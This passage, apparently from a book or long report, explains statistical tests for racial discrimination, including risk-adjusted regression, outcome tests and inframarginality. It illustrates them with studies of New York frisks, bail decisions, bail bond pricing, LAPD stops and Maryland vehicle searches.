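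Risk may not be the only legitimate reason for a frisk. Police might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighbourhoods, or that officers in well-staffed precincts have time for more frisks. When Jung and colleagues controlled for location to allow for such policies, the gap for Hispanic people shrank, but the gap for Black people hardly changed. They caution that controlling for location can bring back included-variable bias, because location is only partly related to any legitimate purpose.

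The frisk rates also varied surprisingly little with risk. Officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people, and the riskiest had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. At every level of risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so both gaps remain however the analyst averages across levels. The averaging does affect the comparison between Black and Hispanic people, because officers frisked Hispanic people more often at low risk and Black people more often at high risk. A single coefficient could show a higher frisk rate for either group, depending on how many people the analyst counts at each level. Jung and colleagues know of no settled legal rule for making this choice.

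### How wrong the risk estimates would have to be

In 2019, Jung and colleagues tested the New York result by supposing that officers noticed a yes-or-no factor they did not record. The analyst chooses how much this factor raises the odds of a frisk, how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon, and how common it is in each racial group. The analyst then uses these choices to recalculate the risks and the gap.

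Jung and colleagues let the factor multiply both odds by up to three and occur in any share of each group. Even in the least favourable case, officers were more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people than white people of equal risk. That was also true after controlling for location.

The researchers chose a limit of three by deleting 20 recorded circumstances, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer", from the artificial data. The range of gaps they calculated with that limit easily included the true gaps. Three is therefore a reasonable benchmark, though an officer might have noticed something more informative than all 20 deleted items.

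The later version replaces these choices with a single number, ε, the largest average error the analyst is prepared to consider:

(1/n) × Σ |true riskᵢ − estimated riskᵢ| ≤ ε.

A computer searches for the true risks that would make the gap as large or as small as possible within this limit. Because outcomes are known for the people who were frisked, the search keeps their average risk in each group at the level estimated from the data. Jung and colleagues argue that one average error is easier to explain to policymakers than several assumptions about an imaginary factor.

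They treated an ε of 0.7 percentage points as severe hidden confounding, which is large relative to the average risk of 1.7%. They divided 76 police precincts into three groups by the racial mix of the people stopped. In precincts where at least 97% of those people were not white, an error of this size could mean that the true gap runs in the opposite direction or is about ten times as large as the estimate. The citywide result was more robust, so the New York data support a conclusion about the city much better than one about precincts where police stopped very few white people.

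### Using the same estimates to find an alternative

A risk-adjusted gap suggests that a disparity is unjustified, but it does not identify a less discriminatory alternative. Grossman and colleagues use the risk estimates to look for one. In their simplest alternative, officers search everyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold and nobody else.

Suppose police search 25% of the Black drivers and 10% of the white drivers they stop. Suppose also that they could find the same amount of contraband by searching every stopped driver with more than a 10% risk of carrying it, and that this would mean searching 20% of Black drivers and 15% of white drivers. The existing disparity would then be larger than it needs to be to find that much contraband.

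Grossman and colleagues applied this comparison to about 1.5 million stops that 50 California police agencies made in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with similar estimated risks of carrying contraband. Under some threshold rules, officers would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities.

The agencies may find such a rule hard to adopt. An officer at the roadside often has only seconds to decide and cannot work through a complicated model, whereas a tax authority choosing whom to audit can. Grossman and colleagues offer their California results mainly as an illustration, and say that proving a legal violation would require a closer look at police practice.

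### Bail judges and the defendants they detained

Risk-adjusted regression needs a risk estimate for every person, but an analyst needs much less information if cases reach decision makers more or less at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this near-random assignment to study 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City judges between November 2008 and November 2013.

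At a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes, a bail judge sets the conditions on which a defendant can go free before trial. The judge is supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, not to punish them. Arnold and colleagues defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The courts assign judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge. Arnold and colleagues checked this and found little relation between defendants' characteristics and the leniency of their judges.

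They compared white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning the same answer to the question of whether they would commit misconduct if released. Their measure is

(1 − m) × G₀ + m × G₁,

where G₀ is the white release rate minus the Black release rate among defendants who would not commit misconduct, G₁ is the same difference among those who would, and m is the share of all defendants who would.

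Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, but the analyst needs only each group's average. Grossman and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge sees 100 defendants from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 60 |
| Would not commit misconduct if released | 81 | 78 |
| Of these, released | 63 (78%) | 54 (69%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 19 | 22 |
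| Of these, released | 7 (37%) | 6 (27%) |

Court records show that the judge released 70 of the 100 people in Group 1 and that 63 of those released committed no misconduct. The only figure missing from the records is how many of the 100 would have committed no misconduct if released. If the analyst knows that this figure is 81, then the judge released 63 of those 81 people, or 78%, and the other 19 people in the group would have committed misconduct.

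That figure could be measured directly from the cases of a judge who released everyone, because defendants are assigned by chance and each judge gets a similar mix. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues measured how the misconduct rate among released defendants changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and extrapolated to a release rate of 100%. They did this separately for white and Black defendants. The result depends on that extrapolation, though they got similar answers when they fitted the curve in several ways.

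In the raw data, 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants went free before trial. The gap was 6.8 percentage points after adjustment for the court and time of the hearing. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of these points, or 62%, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 2.6 points came from differences in average misconduct risk. Also controlling for criminal history, type of charge and similar details reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5, because those controls removed part of the effect that Arnold and colleagues were trying to measure.

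At least 87% of the judges made decisions with some disparate impact. The impact was greater among stricter judges and those who saw a smaller share of Black defendants.

### What the bail estimate combines

The 4.2 points combine several kinds of discrimination. Some judges may dislike Black defendants or hold mistaken beliefs about them. Others may practise statistical discrimination. A judge may also ignore race but rely on criminal records that reflect earlier discrimination by police. Unlike this measure, tests that look at the outcomes of marginal defendants cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination.

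To separate the causes, Arnold and colleagues added a model of how judges weigh risk and how accurately they assess it. They found both racial bias and statistical discrimination. This finding is less certain than the 4.2-point estimate because it requires further assumptions about the judges' behaviour.

Grossman and colleagues object that a judge can't see a defendant's potential for misconduct and can act only on risk. In their example, every defendant has either a 10% or a 40% chance of committing misconduct, and 70% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 are at the lower risk. The judge knows each person's risk and releases only the low-risk defendants. People with equal risk are treated equally, so risk-adjusted regression would show no gap between the groups. Yet the measure used by Arnold and colleagues shows a gap of about 9 points, almost all of the 10-point difference in release rates.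 The judge could reduce that gap only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones.

This is a good reason not to read the 62% as the share of the gap that a court would find unjustified. Arnold and colleagues say that such a gap is probably necessary to win a disparate impact case but may not be sufficient. The objection is weaker if the judge could have known more. Of the 40 people detained in Group 2, 24 would have committed no misconduct, and a better assessment might have identified some of them. Comparing people with equal potential counts the harm to those 24, while comparing people with equal estimated risk treats it as justified.

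Both comparisons also depend on choosing the right outcome. New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but the main analysis counted new arrests as misconduct too. The finding held under other definitions of misconduct. A biased record of the outcome is harder to deal with. If police arrest Black defendants more readily than white defendants for the same conduct, Black defendants will appear riskier than they are, and an analyst using either method will treat part of the disparity as justified.

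## The outcome test, which compares how the chosen cases turn out

An outcome test uses only the results of the cases the decision maker chose, whereas risk-adjusted regression requires an estimate of how everyone would have turned out, including the people passed over. For each group, the analyst calculates the share of borrowers who repaid, new employees who did the job well, or searches that found something.

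When the decision grants a benefit, such as a loan or a job, better results in one group suggest that its members had to meet a higher standard. Worse results are the warning sign when the decision imposes a burden, such as a search. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

### Becker's test for lenders

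The test comes from Gary Becker's work on taste-based discrimination. In the early 1990s, researchers looking for bias in mortgage lending compared approval rates for white and minority applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, and typically concluded that banks rejected too many Black applicants but not too many Asian Americans. In *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) argued that this was the wrong procedure and that researchers should instead check whether banks made more money on loans to minority borrowers than on loans to white ones. A bank that discriminates accepts white applicants who are barely worth lending to and rejects Black applicants who are just as good, so the Black borrowers it accepts should be more profitable on average.

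Suppose a bank has 300 white and 300 Black applicants. In each group, 100 have an 85% chance of repaying, 100 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 95% chance. The bank lends to white applicants with at least a 90% chance but requires 95% from Black applicants. On average, white borrowers will repay 185 of their 200 loans, or 92.5%, and Black borrowers will repay 95 of their 100, or 95%. An analyst could find this gap from a list of loans and repayments, without any data on rejected applicants.

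Repayment is only part of profit, so Becker also wanted researchers to look at interest rates. Suppose another bank makes one-year loans of $10,000, charging white borrowers 8% and Black borrowers 10%. In each group, 95% repay in full and the others repay nothing, but the bank makes an average of $260 on a loan to a white borrower and $450 on a loan to a Black borrower.

Becker acknowledged that researchers usually lack evidence on forgone profits and so compare people with similar schooling, experience and other measurable characteristics.

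### What the test assumes

The outcome test doesn't require the analyst to see everything the decision maker saw. Suppose a loan officer asks applicants to explain any missed payments, and nobody records the explanations. A comparison of approval rates could then suffer from omitted-variable bias. But if the officer uses the explanations to hold everyone to the same standard, a 90% chance of repayment, the borrowers who only just qualify will repay about 90% of the time, whatever their race. The analyst can therefore check the standard from their repayments.

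Bornholz and Heckman call the outcome test a "black box" method, and quote Ayres as saying that outcome tests are not susceptible to the usual concern about omitted variables. They accept this claim only for competitive markets that new firms can freely enter. In such a market, firms compete until the last worker they hire or the last loan they make brings in no extra profit. If the last Black worker hired still brings in a profit, some firm has been turning away good Black applicants, and an analyst can detect this without control variables. In other settings, they say, the analyst has to make sure that the people being compared are equivalent.

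Even in favourable conditions, the outcome test applies only to marginal cases, the people who just met the threshold. Average outcomes can differ between groups held to the same threshold, a problem called inframarginality.

The analyst also has to know the decision maker's goal. If officers search white drivers mainly for guns and Black drivers mainly for small amounts of drugs, the shares of searches that find "contraband" are not comparable between the two groups. Bornholz and Heckman similarly criticize Ayres's work on kidneys for using transplant survival as the outcome after he had put fairness ahead of a small medical gain. Changing the outcome can change which group appears disadvantaged.

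The measure of success must be equally accurate for each group. Suppose an employer sets a higher hiring standard for Black applicants, and as a result 80% of its Black employees do the job well, compared with 70% of its white employees. If biased managers wrongly rate one in eight of the good Black employees as failures, the records will show a 70% success rate for both groups, hiding the bias in hiring. Contraband is harder to misjudge than job performance, although an analyst still relies on officers to record what they found.

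Finally, the decision maker must have chosen people based on their expected success, even if those expectations were wrong. Police often search everyone they arrest, however unlikely they are to find anything, so the results of those searches are weak evidence of how much suspicion officers require. An analyst should separate these searches from the ones officers chose to make. *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research* (Engel, 2008) criticises using the test to decide whether police searches are discriminatory.

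Forecasts avoid the selection problem because the researcher sees a result for everyone the forecaster assessed. Hutchins reports that Ayres cited a study by Kumar and Wolfers of how analysts predicted chief executives' performance. Female chief executives fell short of male analysts' predictions 7% less often than male chief executives did, and beat them 7.7% more often. The male analysts seem to have underestimated the women, and female analysts did not make the same error about the same women. The comparison required no control variables.

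### Bail bonds in New Haven

In *A Market Test for Race Discrimination in Bail Setting* (1994), Ayres and the economist Joel Waldfogel ran an outcome test on judges without tracking what happened to any defendant. They instead studied the prices that bail bond dealers charged in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1990.

A defendant who can't afford bail can pay a dealer a non-refundable fee. The dealer then becomes liable for the full bail if the defendant flees. If dealers compete hard and forfeited bail is their main cost, the fee will settle at the loss they expect:

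fee = chance of flight × bail.

Dividing both sides by the bail gives the bond rate:

fee / bail = chance of flight.

Ayres explains in the Freakonomics piece *Can Bail Bond Dealers Reduce Discrimination?* that a bail bond dealer who charges 4% is in effect estimating a 4% chance that the defendant will flee.

Under Connecticut law, judges had to set the lowest bail that would ensure the defendant's return to court. A judge who applied this standard equally would set higher bail for defendants who were more likely to flee, so that all defendants posed about the same flight risk. Bail bond dealers would then charge Black and white defendants the same rate.

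This reasoning assumes that higher bail still deters a defendant from fleeing after he has paid a nonrefundable fee. Ayres argues that it does, because a dealer will search harder for a defendant when $50,000 is at risk than when $5,000 is, and defendants know this.

After controlling for 11 variables related to the severity of the alleged offences, Ayres and Waldfogel found that judges set bail 35% higher for Black men than for white men, while bond dealers charged Black men rates almost 19% lower. Suppose a white man's bail was $10,000 and the dealer charged 8%, or $800. A comparable Black man would have had bail of $13,500 and paid a rate of about 6.5%, or $875, so his fee would be only about 9% higher. Ayres concludes that competition among dealers may have undone more than half of the disparity.

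Higher bail for Black defendants does not by itself show discrimination, because the judges knew things that were not in the data, and some of that information may have indicated that Black defendants were more likely to flee. But if the judges had set higher bail only to offset that extra risk, the remaining risk would have been equal, and bond dealers would have had no reason to charge Black men less. The lower rates they did charge suggest that the judges demanded a lower risk of flight from Black men than from white men. Comparing averages is also less of a problem here than in lending, because a judge can adjust every defendant's bail, not just the bail of those close to a cut-off.

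The main weakness is that the test uses a price as a proxy for the actual risk. Ayres and Waldfogel considered whether the gap in rates might instead reflect what defendants could afford, the cost of monitoring and finding them, or the collateral they put up, and concluded that none of these explained it. Dealers in New Haven charged less than the legal maximum, which is a sign of competition. Prejudice among the dealers can't explain the result either, since it would have raised the rates for Black defendants.

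Defendants who bought bonds may not have been typical of all defendants. Ayres and Waldfogel acknowledged that this could have affected the gap, but also found lower rates for Black defendants where bail was low. The result would be harder to interpret if judges had used high bail to keep dangerous people in jail, a possibility Ayres and Waldfogel rejected.

The study is good evidence that judges set bail for Black men higher than its legal purpose required, but weaker evidence that they did so because of race. A judge who relied on some neutral factor that exaggerated Black defendants' risk of flight would have produced the same bond rates.

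### Searches above a 20% threshold

In *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, Ayres (2002) assessed how well the test detects racial profiling. He thought the hit rate, the share of searches that find what officers were looking for, was strong evidence of how much suspicion police require on average before a search. He also warned that the test can miss disparate treatment and can suggest it where there is none.

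The test can miss disparate treatment because statistical discrimination does not necessarily lower the hit rate. Suppose police are allowed to search a driver who has at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. Officers rely on two signs, and in each of two groups, 100 drivers show each sign.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the first sign | 25% | 15% |
| Risk with the second sign | 25% | 25% |
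| Hit rate of an officer who uses race accurately | 25% | 25% |
| Hit rate of an officer who ignores race | 25% | 20% |

An officer who knows these figures and uses race will search everyone with the second sign, but only members of Group A with the first. All the searches carry a 25% risk, so the hit rates are equal. But the officer searches one driver and not another who showed the same sign, because of their race, which is disparate treatment that the outcome test does not detect.

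An officer who ignores race searches everyone who shows either sign, because the first sign carries an average risk of 20%, which just meets the standard. This officer's searches succeed 20% of the time for Group B and 25% of the time for Group A. The officer who discriminates therefore passes the test, while the officer who ignores race appears to discriminate against Group B.

The second officer's result is a mild case of a problem with subgroup validity, since the first sign is weaker evidence of contraband in Group B than in Group A. Suppose a different sign indicates a 30% risk in Group A and a 10% risk in Group B. If equal numbers from each group show it, the average risk is again 20%, and an officer who ignores race will search them all. The officer will find contraband in 30% of the Group A searches and 10% of the Group B searches. Ayres points out that in such cases, the refusal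 to treat people differently by race produces the gap in outcomes.

The low hit rate is still a reason for concern, because the police are searching members of Group B at half the level of risk that they themselves consider sufficient. The practice is neutral on its face, but it subjects Group B to more searches for each successful one, and the police standard does not justify the extra searches. This supports a claim of disparate impact, even though the officer has treated everyone alike.

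The right response is less clear. If the police used the sign only for Group A, that would be disparate treatment. If they abandoned it, they would lose the 30 finds in Group A as well as the 10 in Group B. The best solution would be a further detail, unrelated to race, that separates the drivers for whom the sign predicts a find from those for whom it doesn't. That could give the police a less discriminatory alternative.

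If the records include the signs, an analyst can often tell a badly chosen sign from a double standard. Among people who show a bad sign, an officer who relies on it searches the same share of each group. An officer with a lower standard for Group B searches its members because of signs that would not lead to a search in Group A. By comparing people with the same sign, the analyst would also identify the officer who used race accurately, since that officer searched everyone with the first sign in Group A and no one with it in Group B. Ayres concluded that outcome tests can provide credible evidence of profiling, especially when combined with more traditional evidence.

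### Dislike and mistaken beliefs

Becker designed the test to detect dislike, but an employer who wrongly believes that a group is less able will also demand more of its members. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that outcome data cannot distinguish dislike from mistaken beliefs.

In their model, an employer sees each applicant's score on a test that measures ability imperfectly. The employer's estimate of the applicant's ability falls somewhere between that score and the average the employer expects of the applicant's group. The employer hires anyone whose estimated ability reaches a bar. The lowest score that will get someone hired is

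cut-off = ((τ + η) / η) × u − (τ / η) × m,

where u is the bar, m is the group's average ability as the employer believes it to be, τ is how closely the employer thinks ability clusters around that average, and η is how precise the employer thinks the test is. If τ and η are equal, the employer gives the score and the group average the same weight, and the cut-off is simply 2u − m.

Suppose that the true average is 10 in every group, and that the employer requires an ability of 10 from everyone else.

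| Employer's attitude to the group | Bar | Believed average | Lowest score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and well informed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dislikes the group | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Underestimates the group | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Dislikes and overestimates the group | 11 | 12 | 10 |

The employer who dislikes the group and the one who underestimates it both require a score of 12. They hire the same people and get the same results, so no one can tell from the results which employer is which. In the last row, the employer's dislike and mistaken belief cancel out, so that employer passes the test despite being prejudiced.

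Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some participants answered questions as workers and others acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's country (the United States or India), sex, age and details such as favourite drinks and films, but not how well the worker had done. Employers earned more if the workers they hired had answered more questions correctly.

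The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference could have been due to chance. The women had done worse than the men, and that gap was much larger than the gap in wages. An analyst who assumed that the employers had accurate beliefs would have concluded that they disliked Americans and men.

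Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they believed and found a different explanation. The employers mistakenly expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. These mistakes explained most of the gap between Americans and Indians and much of the gap between women and men. Once the employers learned the true averages, they changed their offers to ten further workers in the direction that corrected the mistakes. Employers who had used a belief to hide dislike would have had little reason to change their offers.

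Economists have rarely made this check. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten leading journals published between 1990 and 2018. Researchers tried to determine whether discrimination was taste-based or statistical in 49 of the papers, but tested for inaccurate beliefs in only seven.

The motive seldom matters to a legal claimant, but an employer that wants to fix the problem needs to know it. Accurate information may change how managers behave if they are mistaken about the group, but probably not if they dislike it.

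### The invented employer passes

About 210 of the invented employer's 300 white employees and 105 of its 150 Black employees will do the job well. The success rate is 70% in both groups, so the employer passes the outcome test.

The diploma rule also passed a paired test and a regression that controls for the diploma, but those tests were looking for disparate treatment, and there was none to find. Passing the outcome test is more troubling, because Ayres presents it as a way to detect unjustified disparate impact, and the rule has such an impact. It cut the Black hiring rate to half the white rate without improving the workforce.

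The test misses this because the rule imposed a requirement unrelated to performance, rather than holding Black applicants to a higher standard of performance. This violates the test's condition that the employer choose applicants by their expected success. The test also uses only the people the employer hired, so it leaves out the 400 white and 700 Black applicants the rule excluded, of whom about 280 and 490, respectively, would have done the job well.

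The test would have worked if diploma holders in one group had been more likely to do the job well than those in the other. Suppose 80% of Black diploma holders could do the job well, perhaps because they had overcome greater obstacles to finish school, while the figure for white diploma holders was still 70%. About 120 of the 150 Black employees would then succeed, and their higher success rate would show that the employer could have had a better workforce by hiring more Black diploma holders. The analyst would still have learned nothing about the applicants without diplomas.

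To test the diploma rule itself, the analyst needs outcomes for people with and without diplomas. If the employer hired some applicants without diplomas for a trial period and 70% of them did well, comparing them with employees who had diplomas would show that the requirement served no purpose. The white workers without diplomas at Duke Power provided this kind of evidence in *Griggs*.

### The Los Angeles police

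In 2008, Ayres and his research assistant Jonathan Borowsky used an outcome test and several other comparisons to study the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Since 2001, a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement with the federal government, had required officers to record whom they stopped and what they did next. An outside firm, Analysis Group, had studied about 810,000 of these records from July 2003 to June 2004. According to CBS News, the firm acknowledged racial disparities in some divisions but found "no consistent pattern of race effects". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California obtained the same data through a public records request and asked Ayres to re-examine them.

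Ayres and Borowsky (2008), in *Study of Racially Disparate Outcomes in the Los Angeles Police Department*, compared stop rates across 942 small reporting districts. The raw figures in the ACLU of Southern California's summary of the study, *Racial Profiling & the LAPD*, amount to 4,569 stops a year per 10,000 Black residents, compared with about 1,750 per 10,000 for both white and Hispanic residents. After controlling for local crime rates and other factors, Ayres and Borowsky found that police stopped Black people about 3,400 more times per 10,000 residents than white people, and Hispanic people almost 360 more times.

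These stop rates are the weakest part of the study because they are calculated per resident. A district with few Black residents can have a very high Black stop rate if many of the Black people stopped there live elsewhere. That might explain why the disparity was greater in mostly white neighbourhoods. The ACLU took this pattern as evidence that deploying more officers to minority neighbourhoods did not cause the disparity, and that may also be true.

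The figures for what happened after a stop do not have this problem. Officers were 127% more likely to frisk a stopped Black person than a stopped white person, and 43% more likely to frisk a stopped Hispanic person. They were also more than twice as likely to order Black and Hispanic people out of their vehicles.

Analysis Group had controlled for characteristics of the officers, including their age, sex, complaints and commendations. Ayres and Borowsky left these out. They reasoned that a person's chance of being searched or arrested should not depend on which officer makes the stop, so controlling for officer characteristics would introduce included-variable bias.

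| Officers' likelihood of each action, compared with white people stopped | With officer characteristics | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a Black person to consent to a search | +51% | +76% |
| Asking a Hispanic person to consent to a search | +4% | +16% |
| Arresting a Black person | +21% | +29% |
| Arresting a Hispanic person | +29% | +32% |

The estimate for searches of Hispanic people changed most. It quadrupled, and its t-statistic rose from 1.54, which is too low to rule out chance by the usual standard, to 7.62. (Hutchins prints the revised search and arrest figures the wrong way round, as a comparison with the Justice Department's abstract of the study confirms.)

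Both columns can be correct because they measure different things. Suppose the officers with the most complaints search everyone more often and work mainly where Black people live. The first column compares people who met similar officers, so it comes closer to measuring how each officer treats different races. The second includes the effect of Black people being more likely to meet an officer who searches a lot. That effect belongs in a test of the department's impact on Black residents, but it does not show that any officer treated people differently because of race.

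Ayres and Borowsky looked for bias among the officers by checking whether the disparities shrank when an officer and the person stopped were of the same race, on the assumption that racial bias would affect such officers less. When at least one of the officers was Black, the disparity in arrests of Black people was 9 percentage points smaller. Black officers were also less likely to make stops of Black people that led to no further action.

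This evidence is suggestive, but the department did not assign officers to stops at random. Some of the 9 points could arise because Black officers worked in different districts or had different duties. But if Black officers shared some of their colleagues' biases, the comparison would understate the problem. According to the ACLU of Southern California, Ayres and Borowsky also found that officers who arrested disproportionate numbers of Black people generally did the same with Hispanic people. They excluded as too extreme one officer who had stopped more than 100 Black people, more than 100 Hispanic people and only one white person.

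The outcome test supports the same conclusion. When officers frisked people, they were 42.3% less likely to find a weapon on Black people than on white people. They were also 25% less likely to find drugs on Black people and 33% less likely to find other contraband. The results for Hispanic people were similar. Ayres wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Racial profiling in L.A.* that higher rates of offending could not plausibly justify the extra frisks and searches, because they turned up so much less.

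The weapons figure is the most persuasive, because a frisk has a narrow purpose and does not depend on consent. Consent searches are harder to interpret. People carrying drugs have a reason to refuse, and if innocent Black people feel less free to refuse than innocent white people, searches of Black people will find less even when officers ask everyone on equal grounds. The weapons gap could still reflect inframarginality, or signs of danger that are less reliable for Black people. But if the signs were less reliable, officers would still have been frisking many Black people and finding few weapons.

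The outcome test is hard to interpret when the decision maker also controls the outcome, as officers do with citations. Officers were less likely to cite Black people than white people after a stop. That could reflect leniency, since an officer can choose not to write a ticket, or stops of Black people who had committed no offence. In its summary, the ACLU attributes the difference to such stops, noting that the gap was much smaller for Black officers. Despite the lower rate per stop, Black residents received 2,251 citations per 10,000 people, well above the rate for either of the other groups.

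The police chief, William Bratton, objected that the data were more than four years old and that the study had not controlled for the race of both officers. Ayres accepted the first point but said the department had released nothing newer. He rejected the second for the same reason he had left out the other officer characteristics. Tim Sands, the president of the police union, said that officers often cannot see a driver's race before a stop, and that the data could not prove what 9,700 officers were thinking. Ayres answered that officers can see people's race by the time they decide whether to frisk them, and that he had made no claim about what anyone was thinking. Neither Bratton nor Sands addressed the hit rates. National Review (2008) dismissed the study as ignorance in the guise of Ivy League science.

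The department formally rejected the findings in January 2009. Its leaders told the civilian Police Commission that officers did search minorities more often, but that stop data cannot accurately show whether officers are biased. Bratton called the study "of no value", according to a report reprinted in L.A. Taco's *Racial Profiling Study Results Rejected by LAPD* (2009). The ACLU of Southern California reported that the department also turned down recommendations to test officers for latent bias and to analyse their stop data regularly. Ayres complained that the response ignored most of his analysis, including the disparities after a stop.

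The department was right that the data could not establish any officer's motive, but the study still had value. A finding that officers frisked Black people more often and found fewer weapons is evidence of an unjustified impact whatever their motives were, and it would also have been a reason to carry out the regular analysis that the department refused.

The commission's inspector general later studied stops from 2019 and again found racial disparities in how often police stopped people and in what happened afterwards. LAist's *Watchdog's Report Finds Racial Disparities In LAPD Traffic Stops* (2020) reports that officers perceived 27% of the people in 672,569 stops to be Black, in a city where Black people were 9% of the population. This comparison has the same weakness as the stop rates in the 2008 study.

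## Why averages can mislead the outcome test and how to correct it

An outcome test compares average outcomes, but only the outcomes of people near the cut-off show where it lies. Jung and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank lends only to the better applicants in each group, so its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%. By Becker's reasoning, this gap means the bank set a higher standard for Black applicants, even though it applied the same 90% cut-off to everyone.

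This is inframarginality. The four-point gap reflects how far above the bar the successful applicants in each group happen to be.

Averages can also hide a real double standard. Suppose half of another bank's white applicants have a 99% chance of repaying and half have a 92% chance, while its Black applicants are split between 95% and 92%. The bank requires a 90% chance of repayment from white applicants and a 94% chance from Black applicants. It lends to every white applicant, and they repay 95.5% of the time. It lends only to the Black applicants with the higher chance of repaying, and they repay 95% of the time. The outcome test does not detect that the bank rejected Black applicants who were as likely to repay as white applicants it accepted.

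### When the last person chosen is also misleading

Comparing only the marginal cases is the obvious remedy, but it can also fail. Bornholz and Heckman describe a situation where this happens, in which one group consists of people of middling ability and the other contains a few excellent people and many very weak ones. The following example illustrates their case with invented numbers.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of doing the job well |
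|---|---|---|
| Black, stronger | 20 | 95% |
| White | 100 | 60% |
| Black, weaker | 80 | 10% |

An employer with 70 posts that cares only about hiring the best workers will hire the 20 stronger Black applicants and then 50 white ones. The last Black worker hired has a 95% chance of success, and the last white worker 60%. A gap like that would normally mean that the employer had passed over good Black applicants, but here the next Black applicant has only a 10% chance.

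Becker's reasoning therefore depends on an assumption that Bornholz and Heckman call continuity. People may differ in ability, but for anyone the employer hires there must be others who are nearly as good. This is reasonable for a bank with thousands of applicants but not for a department hiring two professors.

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with inframarginality. Each uses an assumption about how people behave or how risk is distributed in place of the missing information about the margin.

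### If drivers respond to the police

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) argued that averages can be trusted when the people being judged react to the decision maker, using the example of police searching cars for drugs.

In their model, an officer gains 1 from a successful search and pays a cost of t for every search. Searching a type of driver is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs is greater than t. A driver who carries drugs gains u if the police do not search the car and loses j if they do. If police search this type of driver with probability γ, carrying drugs is worth

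(1 − γ) × u − γ × j.

Suppose drivers of one type carry drugs more often than t. Officers will search all of them, carrying drugs will stop paying, and fewer will do it. If drivers of that type carry drugs less often than t, officers will stop searching them and more will take the risk. The process settles when the drivers' expected gain is zero and their rate of carrying drugs is exactly t. Setting the expression to zero gives

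γ = u / (u + j).

Search rates can therefore differ widely between groups without any prejudice. If drivers in one group gain 1 from carrying drugs when they aren't searched and lose 4 when they are, police search 20% of them. If drivers in another group gain 1 and lose 1.5, police search 40%. Searches of both groups succeed at the same rate, t. Every driver the police might search is equally likely to have drugs, so the average case is also a marginal case and the inframarginality problem disappears. An officer prejudiced against Black drivers acts as if searching them costs less, which lowers their t, and so their hit rate, below that of white drivers.

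Knowles and colleagues tested this on 1,590 searches by Maryland state police on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. The police had kept the records under a settlement with the ACLU. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched, although a study for the ACLU had found that only 18% of motorists were Black. Yet the hit rates were 34% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which indicates prejudice under the model, but this figure is based on only 97 searches.

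The ACLU's lawyers had already used similar figures from Maryland to argue the opposite. Police found contraband on 28.4% of the Black motorists and 28.8% of the white motorists they searched, and the lawyers argued that searching so many Black drivers was unnecessary. Knowles and colleagues thought it ironic that anyone would offer equal hit rates as evidence of racism. But the two arguments are about different things, because even if the model is right, equal hit rates rule out only discrimination motivated by dislike, not statistical discrimination.

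The result also depends on what the police want. In the version published in 2001, Knowles and colleagues warn that if officers value only large finds, the same data would suggest bias against white motorists.

### Doubts about the equilibrium

The model implies that once police consider a type of driver worth searching, nothing about the driver helps to predict the result of the search. Young men in sports cars and elderly women in saloons should have the same hit rate if police search both. Persico and Todd (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, found some support for this in Wichita, Kansas, where hit rates did not differ by race, sex or age and differed only slightly by time of day. They also showed that the argument still holds when officers differ in how burdensome they find a search, and when drivers can switch cars or pay someone else to carry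 the drugs. The argument does not cover a force in which some officers are biased against Black drivers and others against white drivers, because the two biases could cancel out in the overall hit rates.

Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, object that troopers are trained to look for signs of guilt during a stop, such as nervousness or a smell in the car. Drivers can avoid buying a car that attracts attention, but they may not be able to control signs such as sweating. If drivers carrying drugs look more suspicious than others, officers will search some people who are far above the threshold, and the inframarginality problem returns.

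Deterrence may also be weaker than the model requires. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, a reply to the paper with the same main title, Dharmapala and Stephen Ross allowed for the fact that police never see many of the people who carry drugs. Some drivers will then carry drugs however often officers search the cars they do stop. With this change and two levels of offence in the model, the Maryland data were consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice.

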